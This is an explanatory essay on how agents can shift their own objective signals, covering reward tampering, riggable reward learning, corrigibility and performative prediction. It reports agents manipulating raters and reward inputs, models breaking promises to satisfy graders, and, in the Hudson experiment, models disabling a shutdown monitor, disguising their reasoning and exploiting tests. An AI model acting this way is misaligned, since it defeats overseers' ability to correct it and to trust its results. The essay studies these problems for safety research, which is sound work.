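# When an agent's own actions can shift the signal that defines its objective

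## How an objective signal is produced and where an agent's actions can enter it

An objective signal is the number or label that people train or select an agent to improve, such as a game score, a click, a star rating, or a mark from an automatic grader. The agent may be anything that chooses actions, from a thermostat to a chatbot. The signal is a fair proxy for how well the agent is doing as long as doing well is the only way to raise it. Many real systems do not meet that condition. A chatbot can influence the people who rate it because it talks to them, and a bank's lending decisions determine whose repayment it can record.

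Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the difficulty with an envelope. In the first version, someone tells a new agent to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what that person wrote but can't change it. In the second, the agent must maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, so its easiest course is to write in a reward that is trivial to maximise. In the third, it must maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what would have been there otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues call the first and third versions uninfluenceable, meaning that the result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can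 discover but not change.

They add that this holds if the agent properly obeys the instruction, and the conclusion depends heavily on that condition. An engineer who builds the first version will probably have a machine read a piece of paper. An agent that can swap the paper can raise its score, even though it cannot change the past.

### Fixed rewards and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent on such a number. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, to increase expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.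 The policy starts out random, and the temperature swings wildly. After much trial and error, the policy settles on heating the room when it is cold.

The agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t. The horizon is the number of future steps that count, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0, only the present step counts and the agent is myopic. The choice of γ matters because many ways of shifting a signal increase the reward only after a delay.

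In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward function is a static part of the environment. Nobody can write down a function that measures how good an answer to an arbitrary question is, so developers of language models learn one from people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, then learns to give the answers scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of a rater preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

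In the basic form of training on human feedback, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Third, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the answer.

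In the basic recipe, the raters finish their work before reinforcement learning starts, so the model in training cannot influence them. Other designs interleave rating and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes an influential 2017 system by Christiano and co-authors in which the reward predictor kept learning from comparisons of the agent's behaviour while the agent maximised the predicted reward. Armstrong and colleagues point out that when learning and optimising overlap like this, the human's feedback itself becomes a target of optimisation.

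### Four points of entry

Every useful reward depends on the agent's actions. A thermostat could learn nothing from a score that stayed the same whatever the heater did. Because the agent has to be able to affect the signal, what matters is the route by which its actions do so.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is the parameters of the reward function. For the thermostat, these parameters are the 70 and the 2. The designers want the agent to raise R by changing S, but if its actions also reach Θ, R can go up without any improvement in S. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended parameters, Θ\*, from those in force at time t, Θₜ. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the designers care about R(Sₜ; Θ\*).

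A reward function also usually works from an observation, such as a sensor reading, rather than from the state itself, and an action may change the parameters that link the two. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on either the function or its input. Actions may also determine which outcomes get a score. A thermostat with a few more options than Lambert's can illustrate these four points of entry.

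| Point of entry | What the action changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | the state S | the thermostat heats the room |
| Measurement | the link between the state and the observation | it warms the sensor and leaves the room cold |
| Standard | the parameters Θ that turn an observation into a score | it moves the target to whatever the temperature already is |
| Selection | which outcomes get a score | it stops the recorder on cold nights, which raises its average |

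Selection is easy to overlook because every individual score can be correct. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) found it in much of the literature on automated decisions. Their paper, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops by which part of the process the decision affects. A hiring algorithm gets data on the skills of the people it hired, a lending algorithm gets repayment data from the people who received loans, and a policing algorithm registers crime where the police patrolled. If the data came in regardless of the decision, this loop would not exist. People can also select themselves out. Speech recognition works less well for non-native speakers, so some may stop using it, which leaves developers with even less of their speech to train on.

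Lending also shows two of the other routes. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, which is a measurement of the ability to repay. A lender who expects a default may charge more interest, which makes the default more likely by changing the outcome itself. Which routes are legitimate depends on the job. Changing the outcome is the only route the thermostat is free to use, but a forecast of default should describe the borrower without helping to cause the default.

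Pagan and colleagues have no separate category for the standard, perhaps because whether a loan is repaid doesn't depend on who judges it. They do describe news recommendations that change a reader's political opinions. If that reader's clicks or ratings are also the objective signal, then the reader is the standard, which the recommender has changed.

### Tracing the routes in a diagram

Causal influence diagrams are a way to draw and check these routes. Square decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, diamond utility nodes represent what it maximises, and round chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it decides.

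*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) diagrams a recommender that picks posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some suit the user better than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the diagram contains the path posts → opinions → clicks.

Under the path test, influencing a variable X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the agent cannot affect X or X makes no difference to the reward. The formal definition behind the test uses a hypothetical in which the agent can choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. If that choice would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on X. The user's influenced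 opinions meet the path condition, but the opinions the user held beforehand do not, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, even though they affect clicks just as much.

The test can also help identify repairs. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, which removes the arrow from influenced opinions to reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked with those original preferences, so they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time to keep the effect of earlier posts out of the data.

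In the second version of the envelope example, a path runs from the agent's pen to the contents and then to the reward. In the other two, no arrow runs from the agent to the contents that matter. The agent may still have a reason to open the envelope, but only because what it reads can inform its later decisions, which affect the reward. When every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only motive for acting on the variable is to learn from it. Even that motive can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues, in the reward tampering paper, mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

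A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, but it doesn't have to. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent gains nothing by altering it, yet the arrows are the same as for any other reward function. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim because it excludes every kind of dependence. If the designers left out an arrow because nobody thought of that route, a test based on the diagram will pass a system that it should have failed. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is compared with others, and it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

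### Influence, incentives and what training picks up

An agent can influence something without gaining anything by it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, design a training method that gives an agent no credit for reward it earns through its effects on "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs. The resulting agent has no incentive to change those beliefs, but it may still change them systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the beliefs respond to unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues compare the good case to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be similarly stable, but call proving such stability an open problem.

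An agent can lack an incentive to change people's preferences without having an incentive to keep them fixed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) often prefer that an agent simply lack the incentive to change them, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

The same paper calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is revealed if the learning method would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the agent actually behaves that way. For example, if a recommender is scored on predicting clicks and some users are harder to predict than others, an incentive to drive those users away is present. A myopic learner gets no credit for changing its audience, so the incentive stays hidden.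 An outer training loop that compares whole recommenders over a longer period may reveal the incentive, even though the score is unchanged. The recommender may still not pursue it, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another behaviour scores higher.

This is why a system's good behaviour is weak evidence about its incentives. Recent work on language models suggests what has to happen before a rewarded behaviour spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes an experiment on a small artificial policy with a trait that was not rewarded but correlated with a quality that was. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, but it could not change if none of the available actions showed it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that, in a working model, how far a behaviour grows during reinforcement learning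 depends on how common it was beforehand and on its advantage under the reward. An equation based on this, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Neither result concerns agents that shift their own signal, but the same logic ought to apply to them, so an incentive to influence the rater can have no effect on behaviour until some version of the agent happens to try doing so.

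None of this requires intention. A policy can earn high reward without representing the reward at all, though some models do seem to track it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents, one to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other to believe that it rewards honesty. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when trained to believe that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The experiment measured how much the model adapts to a grader,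 not whether it would try to change one. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader is better placed to notice when the grader can be influenced.

An independent signal can still be a bad one. The person who wrote in the envelope an hour ago may have written something foolish, and the agent will maximise it anyway. A thermostat rewarded for the temperature in the hall may leave the bedrooms freezing without touching the sensor, the target or the recorder. Everitt and colleagues concede that even a design that removes every motive for tampering leaves open how to specify a good reward function. Independence may also make mistakes harder to fix. Armstrong and colleagues argue that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly steer it, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance.

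## A child who learns its goal by choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand. A child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so it asks one of its parents and adopts whatever career that parent names. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives a reward of 1, whichever parent the child asks.

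The child can ask either the mother (M) or the father (F), and the answer can be banker (B) or doctor (D), so there are four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. A learning rule ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after each complete history h. Under this child's rule, R_B has probability 1 after MB or FB, and R_D has probability 1 after MD or FD.

An agent that learns this way chooses the policy π that maximises

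V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

R(h), the ordinary part of the formula, is how well a history scores under a given reward function. P(R | h, ρ) determines which reward function applies, and that also depends on what the agent did. The child may therefore be choosing its own reward function when it chooses which parent to ask.

### Three sets of beliefs about the parents

The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. Armstrong and colleagues keep the learning rule fixed and change only the child's prior, the probability it gives each world before it asks.

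Start with parents who agree. The child gives BB and DD a probability of ½ each. Asking either parent tells it which world it lives in, and nothing it does can change that. With this prior, the rule is uninfluenceable. By definition, that means there is some fixed assignment η of reward functions to worlds such that, for every R and every h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ stands for a world and P(μ | h) is the agent's belief in that world after history h. The agent's actions can change what it believes about the world, but the world alone fixes the goal. Here η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD.

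Now suppose the child is certain that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. It asks its mother and gets 10, because asking its father would get it only 1. This makes the rule riggable. To define the term, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after a history: e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R. A rule is unriggable if, from every partial history g onwards, the expected average

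Σ_h P(h | g, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. For this child the sum is R_B if it asks its mother and R_D if it asks its father, so it is picking a career rather than learning which one is right.

Unriggability is a version of the familiar principle that nobody can expect an honest check to move their beliefs, on average, in a chosen direction. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning and manipulating learning*, gives the example of a coin that somebody has tossed and left on a rock. An agent starts out 50-50 that it landed heads and becomes certain when it looks. If the agent can only look, its possible later beliefs still average 50-50. If it can also place the coin heads up before its last look, it can be sure in advance of seeing heads, even though its prior and its updating rule have not changed.

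Now suppose the child thinks all four worlds are equally likely. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of hearing either answer, so the expected average is (R_B + R_D)/2 under every policy. The rule is therefore unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Suppose, for contradiction, that a suitable assignment η exists. After MB, the child considers BB and BD equally likely and is certain of R_B. Two probabilities can average 1 only if both are 1, so η must assign R_B to BD. After FD, the child considers BD and DD equally likely and is certain of R_D, so η must likewise assign R_D to BD. It can't assign both, so no such η exists. This means that when the parents disagree, the right career isn't determined until the child picks a parent.

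Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that being uninfluenceable is like having no effect on any individual case in an experiment, while being unriggable is like having no effect on average. In the world BD, asking the father instead of the mother changes the child's goal from banker to doctor. In DB it does the reverse, so the effects cancel on average if the two worlds are equally likely.

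Armstrong (2021) points out in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* that this balance requires the child to give BD and DB exactly the same probability. If the child finds one parent's diary, the two probabilities will probably differ, and the rule becomes riggable. Armstrong contrasts this with a ghost that will possess whichever parent the child asks and give its own opinion. The odds of hearing each answer are the same as before, but finding the ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally. A rule that stays unriggable as the agent learns more about the world must have a common cause like this behind the answers.

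### The chess player who prefers to lose

An agent can also exploit a rule that stays balanced. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. On heads, it plays White and gets a reward function that equals 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays Black and gets the opposite function, which equals 1 if White does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

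If the agent leaves the reward functions alone, it gets White's on heads. If it swaps them, it gets White's on tails. The chance is ½ either way, so the rule is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent always plays one side with the other side's reward function. Losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the functions and then loses on purpose.

The swap changes the situations in which the agent gets each goal, but not how often it gets each one. Rohin Shah (2020), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes a student who manipulates a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The overall mix of deadlines stays the same, so the process still counts as unriggable.

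Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, and that the reverse is almost true. Every unriggable rule has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly on a larger set of worlds, with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every history. Since a policy's value depends only on those averages, both rules lead to the same optimal behaviour.

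The child with four equally likely worlds is an example. Suppose a new assignment gives 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to BB, 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B to DD, and an even mixture of R_B and R_D to both BD and DB. After MB, the child considers BB and BD equally likely, and the average of their functions is R_B. The other three histories work out the same way.

This theorem offers less protection than it may seem to. Nobody proposed 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D as a goal for the child. *Learning and manipulating learning* notes that the larger set of worlds may also have to include impossible ones. Because the equivalent rule produces the same behaviour, the chess player's uninfluenceable counterpart also loses on purpose.

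An uninfluenceable rule can also be plainly bad. Armstrong describes three such rules in an earlier post, *Reward function learning: the learning process*: keeping a goal that never changes, learning what an adult wants and doing the opposite, and asking an infant who answers at random.

Koen Holtman, a researcher who commented on *Learning and manipulating learning*, thinks this line of mathematics is most likely a dead end. Holtman imagines a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and a learning rule that assigns this function probability 1 whatever happens. No action can change that goal, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The example is sound, but uninfluenceability is still useful because it protects the standard by which outcomes are scored. The drug changes the outcome, or the measurement if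 the smile was meant to indicate happiness, and both need separate protection.

### Giving up reward under every possible goal

Riggable rules have a defect that doesn't depend on which goal is right. Take the child whose mother will say banker and whose father will say doctor, and make asking the mother cost 1 under both reward functions:

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Goal the child ends up with | Reward it receives |
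|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either goal. The child asks its mother anyway, because 9 is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does so relative to another if its best possible outcome is worse than the other's worst under every reward function the rule could select. They prove that a learning rule is riggable if and only if, after some relabelling of its reward functions, the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, without changing the link between what the agent sees and which label it ends up with.

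The proof generalizes the table. If a rule is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The proof relabels the reward functions so that every function gives 1 less after a than after b. In particular, R₁ gives a reward of 1 after a and 2 after b, while R₂ gives −1 after a and 0 after b. An agent that takes a gets 1 under R₁, and an agent that takes b gets 0 under R₂. The optimal agent therefore takes a, although b gives more reward under both functions.

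The relabelling clause matters because the original child faces no penalty and so sacrifices nothing. A riggable rule may do no visible damage with the rewards its designers try, but it could still do damage if the rewards change. In practice they may well change, because every new task has its own penalties. Shah's student example shows a sacrifice under realistic rewards. The student would do best to start the project today whatever the deadline, but instead spends today persuading the teacher to extend it.

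We also can't tell whether a rule is riggable by inspecting the agent's behaviour. For any learning rule, the value formula above amounts to maximising a single ordinary reward function, Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h). Armstrong and colleagues note that this function alone doesn't show whether the rule behind it is riggable, so they judge the learning process instead of the behaviour.

### The child in a gridworld

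Armstrong and colleagues put the example on a 4-by-3 grid to see whether an ordinary training method would find these strategies. The father is one square west of the agent's starting square, and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and every turn carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, its goal is an even mixture of R_B and R_D.

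They trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates from repeated trials how much reward each action will eventually bring, and ran each setup 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. A second agent's goal was "whatever the mother would say if asked", so it did not need to visit her if it could already predict her answer.

| Possible answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Nominal reward | True reward | Second agent's reward |
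|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, the standard agent walks to her and back to hear an answer it could have predicted. Its learning rule uses only answers it has actually heard, so the money isn't worth 10 until it hears this one. The detour reduces its reward by 0.4 and is a case of sacrificing reward with certainty, since going straight to the money is better under both reward functions.

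When both parents are certain to say doctor, the agent avoids asking them. Asking would replace its mixed goal with R_D, which gives no points for the money. If it doesn't ask, it can count half of the money's 10 points, minus 0.1 for the single move. Under the correct goal, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 points for the move.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the agent asks its father because he is closer. If the parents agree, which happens half the time, this is harmless and the agent gets 5.2 on average. If they disagree, the agent fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its overall average is 2.45.

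Two of these results depend on the decision to trust the mother. If the father's answer were the correct one, the agent that asks him would earn its full 5.2, and the agent that visits the mother to hear "banker" would end with −0.5 instead of 9.5. The refusal to ask is the most robust result, since both parents would have said doctor. The environment is small enough to work out the best policies by hand. The runs show that plain Q-learning also finds them, so in this setting the training method reveals the incentive to rig.

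### Learning what would have happened

The second agent is an instance of a general repair. Take any learning rule ρ, however riggable, and fix a default policy π in advance. Then define the correct goal in each world μ as whatever ρ would have concluded if the agent had followed the default policy there:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the agent actually does, so the new rule meets the definition of uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default was to go east three times, which leads to the mother. In the version of the envelope example based on what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the default is to do nothing. The agent is free to depart from the default, but its actions bear on the goal only by helping it find out what the default would have led to.

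The choice of default policy determines the child's goal. If the default had been to walk west, the father would have been the authority. Standing still would have left the child with an even mixture of the two careers forever, because under this rule the child learns only from answers.

The designers must also define "asking" and "parent" exactly, which Armstrong and colleagues connect to the unsolved problem of tying a program's symbols to things in the world. A loose definition is easy to exploit. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the secret parts of a forum if they know the password. Letting the bot ask users for the password does no harm, but if it can also send them other messages, it has a reason to tell them the password and then ask for it.

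Armstrong and colleagues also give a purely algebraic fix that corrects the reward functions after each action to cancel any expected shift. This makes a rule unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable, and it can produce the same sort of odd goal as before, one and a half times one reward function minus half of another.

### Goals that people can correct later

People who build such systems usually expect to make mistakes and want to correct them later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that allows these corrections is almost certainly riggable. A correction depends on what people see and what they think of it, and a running agent affects both.

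*Learning and manipulating learning* uses a story about two guards to show how a sensible precaution can create the problem. One guard always lies and the other always tells the truth, and an agent wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. If the agent immediately asks a guard at random and treats the answer as final, it may well learn the wrong thing, but it is learning about something outside its control. If it must first find out which guard is truthful, it has time to act before the answer counts. If it then expects to hear "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can put off asking indefinitely, or force the truthful guard to say "death".

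One response is to tolerate some rigging. Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the learning process* says that anything involving human feedback is generally influenceable and riggable, but that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities. Armstrong and colleagues also leave open whether there are "almost unriggable" processes that are easier to specify and modify.

Shah instead blames training that improves the robot's actions but leaves its inference rule fixed, so the robot learns actions that manipulate the rule's result. In Shah's example, a robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for it to grip, so it throws away the bananas, sees her eat an apple, and infers a preference that it can easily satisfy. Alice does prefer apples, but the robot would have reached the same conclusion if she preferred bananas. Shah would train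 both the actions and the inference rule, as in assistance games, where the robot treats the human's preferences as an unknown fact and tries to satisfy them. A robot that reasons correctly in such a game would infer nothing about Alice's preference from her choice once the bananas are gone.

Such a robot also has a reason to accept correction, because an instruction to stop is evidence about what the human wants. This holds only if its model of the human is good enough. The technical term for an assistance game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that minor changes to the assumptions that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that feedback is free can produce agents that resist correction.

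Some researchers doubt that a capable agent will accept correction at all. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and says that simple definitions of it have problems even in toy models.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility and offers a way to achieve it. People may change the agent's goal through designated channels, and the agent should have no reason to block or provoke a change. In one example, an agent must reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes sends a request to shut down. A button off the direct path disables the requests. If the designers reward the agent only for reaching the target, it ignores the requests. If they forbid it from ignoring requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it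 loops back to trigger a request.

Hudson gives every action a two versions: a₀ refuses any update that arrives and a₁ accepts it. Refusing costs nothing, so a detour to the button would only waste time. The agent then receives an immediate reward for the action it selects:

reward for a₀ = Q(s, a₀)
reward for a₁ = Q(s, a₀) + δ

Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward the agent predicts, under its original goal, for taking the action in state s and refusing updates. The agent gets this reward as if it had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. It therefore goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. It gets the bonus whether or not a request comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one. The agent is also myopic (γ = 0), so it gets no further reward for keeping its goal.

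This process is still riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, because the agent's route affects whether anybody changes its goal. Hudson's approach removes the agent's incentive to influence its goal but not its ability to do so. That seems the more promising compromise if people are to keep the power to correct an agent, though it depends on several conditions. The original goal must not include a preference about which goal the agent has. An action must have the same results whatever goal the agent holds, apart from the updates themselves. Blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it will be indifferent between blocking and not blocking.

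Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models got coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks. These results show how models act when a prompt describes such a goal, but Hudson leaves open how well they would learn it in training.

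The cheating is unsurprising, because the transformation preserves whatever the original goal rewards. If Holtman's agent had a transformed goal, it would keep drugging its teacher until a correction came, then accept the correction. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and that it may accidentally block an update while pursuing something else.

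## A forecast that changes the outcome it is scored on

When a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges more interest, which makes the default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the distribution of what they predict.

The bank records every default correctly, and the formula that compares forecasts with defaults never changes. But the model influences the outcomes its forecasts are scored against, so it can reduce its error either by forecasting better or by pushing borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to forecast.

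Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, begin with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows from publishing the forecast ŷ, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, such a forecast must exist, because the graph of R is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ.

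Suppose a candidate would get 45% of the vote after a forecast of 0% and 55% after a forecast of 100%, with the vote share rising linearly in between. A forecast of 50% would then come true. The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it, that it is the only one, or that the forecaster's scoring rule will reward it.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues bring the problem into machine learning with a function they call the distribution map, which takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. When forecasts have no influence, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning. The map does not depend on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

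Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E\_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

The parameters appear twice, once in the forecast and once in the data. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

performatively stable: θ\_PS = arg min\_θ E\_{z∼D(θ\_PS)} ℓ(z; θ)

performatively optimal: θ\_PO = arg min\_θ E\_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

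In the first line, the data stay fixed while θ varies, whereas in the second they vary with θ. If the bank's model is stable, the bank can set its rates by the model, wait to see who defaults, and find that no other model fits those defaults better. If the model is optimal, no other model would have a lower loss if the bank used it instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces give nobody a reason to replace it, even if a different model would do better.

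### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two ideas differ. Each toss comes with a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, the model forecasts ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. μ is the coin's bias regardless of the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the chance of heads. We can set both μ and ε to 0.2.

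A modeller who ignores the feedback sets θ to 0.2 and forecasts a 70% chance of heads when X = 1. Once that forecast is public, the true chance is 74%. The modeller refits the model to the new tosses and gets θ = 0.24, but publishing the new forecast moves the chance to 74.8%, so the next fit gives 0.248. Each fit equals μ plus ε times the previous fit, so the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%.

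The optimal model is a different one. If the forecast is f and the true chance is p, the expected squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the coin's unpredictability. Refitting treats p as fixed, so it can reduce only the first term. Minimising the performative risk can also reduce the second, by pushing p away from ½. For this coin, the risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3.

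| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance when X = 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| After one retraining | 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model forecasts 83.3% although the true chance is 76.7%. The exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the loss, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.0086. If the coin moves away from its forecast, the same formula implies that the optimal model understates the chance. When ε is −0.2, it forecasts 64.3% although the true chance is 67.1%, because a higher forecast would bring the coin closer to even.

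Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk, which they call learning and steering. Retraining uses only learning. On tosses produced under the stable model, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable model (0.1944 versus 0.1875), so nobody refitting to those tosses would choose it, even though it does better once deployed.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to exaggerate is present in both cases, but retraining keeps it hidden and minimising performative risk reveals it. Ordinary model selection can reveal it too. A company that deploys several models to different groups of customers and keeps the one with the lowest error is, even if unknowingly, selecting on performative risk.

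Retraining still affects the coin, though. The stable model raises the chance of heads from 70% to 75%, but retraining doesn't reward the model for that change.

### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the feedback is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their theorem uses three quantities:

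- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to turn one pile of probability into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. As a function of θ, the loss is a bowl that is nowhere flatter than γ.

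Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data produced by θ. Then, for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

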